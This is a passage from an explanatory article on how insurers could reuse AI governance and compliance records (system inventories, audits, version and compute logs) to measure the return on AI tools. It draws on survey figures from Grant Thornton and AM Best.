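Regulators may also learn little about ordinary AI tools. The NAIC distinguishes systems that make or suggest a decision from those that only provide information. A tool that summarises claim files might fall into the second group. Its financial impact could also be below the threshold for materiality, which the regulator or the insurer sets. If that threshold were $5 million, a tool costing $1.67 million a year could be useless and still not reach it. The insurer would include the tool in its total number of AI systems but might not have to say much more about it.

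Imsirovic of AM Best said that when AI prepares claim summaries, the person reviewing them needs enough information, time and authority to question the result. Careful review uses up some of the time that the summaries save, which also affects the return.

### Could insurers pass a review?

Many insurers are unsure they could prove their AI is well governed. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed 100 insurance executives for its 2026 AI Impact Survey. Insurance Journal reported that only 24% were very confident they could pass an independent review of AI governance within 90 days, although 61% said their boards had established AI governance policies. At least 37% therefore reported a board policy but were not very confident of passing.

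One likely reason is that records are scattered. According to Grant Thornton's *Insurance insights* (2026), 68% of insurance companies said their AI controls were fragmented across teams and tools. An actuarial department might test its pricing model thoroughly while the claims department keeps separate notes about its chatbot, and the company might not be able to assemble a complete record in three months.

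The executives were much more positive about results. Of the 100, 52% said AI had driven revenue growth and half said it had reduced costs. In AM Best's survey, 78% saw no effect on premium growth, so at most 22% could have seen an increase. Chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap, since the combined margin of error is about 12 points.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions, because an insurer's revenue can include investment income and fees as well as premium. Grant Thornton's respondents may also work for companies that are further along with AI, as 62% described their AI as scaling across functions. Even if both explanations are right, the executives may not have measured the growth they credited to AI.

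Forty-four percent of the executives said governance or compliance problems had contributed to failed or underperforming AI projects. Those problems could include too little checking, as when an insurer launches an untested tool and has to withdraw it, or slow checking, as when a useful tool waits a year for approval. Delay probably accounts for some of the 44%, since 56% named regulatory or compliance uncertainty as a top barrier to expanding AI.

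Grant Thornton argues that tested governance improves ROI by giving insurers the confidence to use AI for more valuable work. This is plausible, but the firm advises companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

### Using regulators' records to measure returns

An insurer that prepares for an AI examination already does some of the work needed to measure a return. The table shows how it could reuse records that regulators or rating agencies might want to see.

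| Record | How it could help measure a return | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems and their uses | Identifies the systems that need an ROI figure | The cost of each system |
| Launch date and version | Shows which results belong to which system | Performance before the launch |
| Tests of accuracy and monitoring | Reveals whether a system is getting worse | The financial value of greater accuracy |
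| Customer complaints | Reveals some of the harm from errors | Errors that customers do not notice or report |
| Examples of staff overruling the AI | Shows that staff find and correct errors | Time spent on checking |

The list of systems may be the most useful of these, because an insurer can't calculate the return on a tool it has forgotten about. If the invented insurer has 40 AI systems and spends two working days on each to record its yearly cost, the person responsible for its results and the best available baseline, the work would cost about $38,000 at $60 an hour. The records would show where the money goes and which systems are expensive enough to justify a trial, though they wouldn't provide 40 reliable ROI figures.

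Audits could also serve both purposes. In the earlier example, checking whether the summarising tool increased errors would cost about $400,000, half for auditing claims handled with the tool and half for auditing a comparison group. If a regulator already expected the insurer to audit the claims handled with the tool, adding the comparison group would cost only another $200,000. The first audit would show the regulator how often errors occur, but the board would need the comparison to know whether the tool had made them more common.

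A version number may not be enough to identify what the insurer tested. Imsirovic cited research by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which AI models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when given ten times as much computing, without retraining. Letting an agent make more attempts at each insurance claim could likewise change its accuracy, cost and risk, even if the model stays the same. The insurer should record how much computing the system uses and what it has permission to do, both for regulators and for ROI calculations.

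Even good compliance records can't replace a baseline or a comparison group. An examiner may reasonably accept a model that reads 98% of invoices correctly in a test, however accurate staff were before. But if staff already managed 97%, the model improved accuracy by only one point, and if they managed 99%, it made accuracy worse.

Some insurers may prefer to keep the two sets of records apart. If a report credits a claims tool with large savings, a regulator could ask about staff cuts or unfair refusals, so legal advisers may want managers to write as little as possible about the financial benefits. That would be a poor reason not to measure them, because wrongly refused claims can easily be mistaken for savings.
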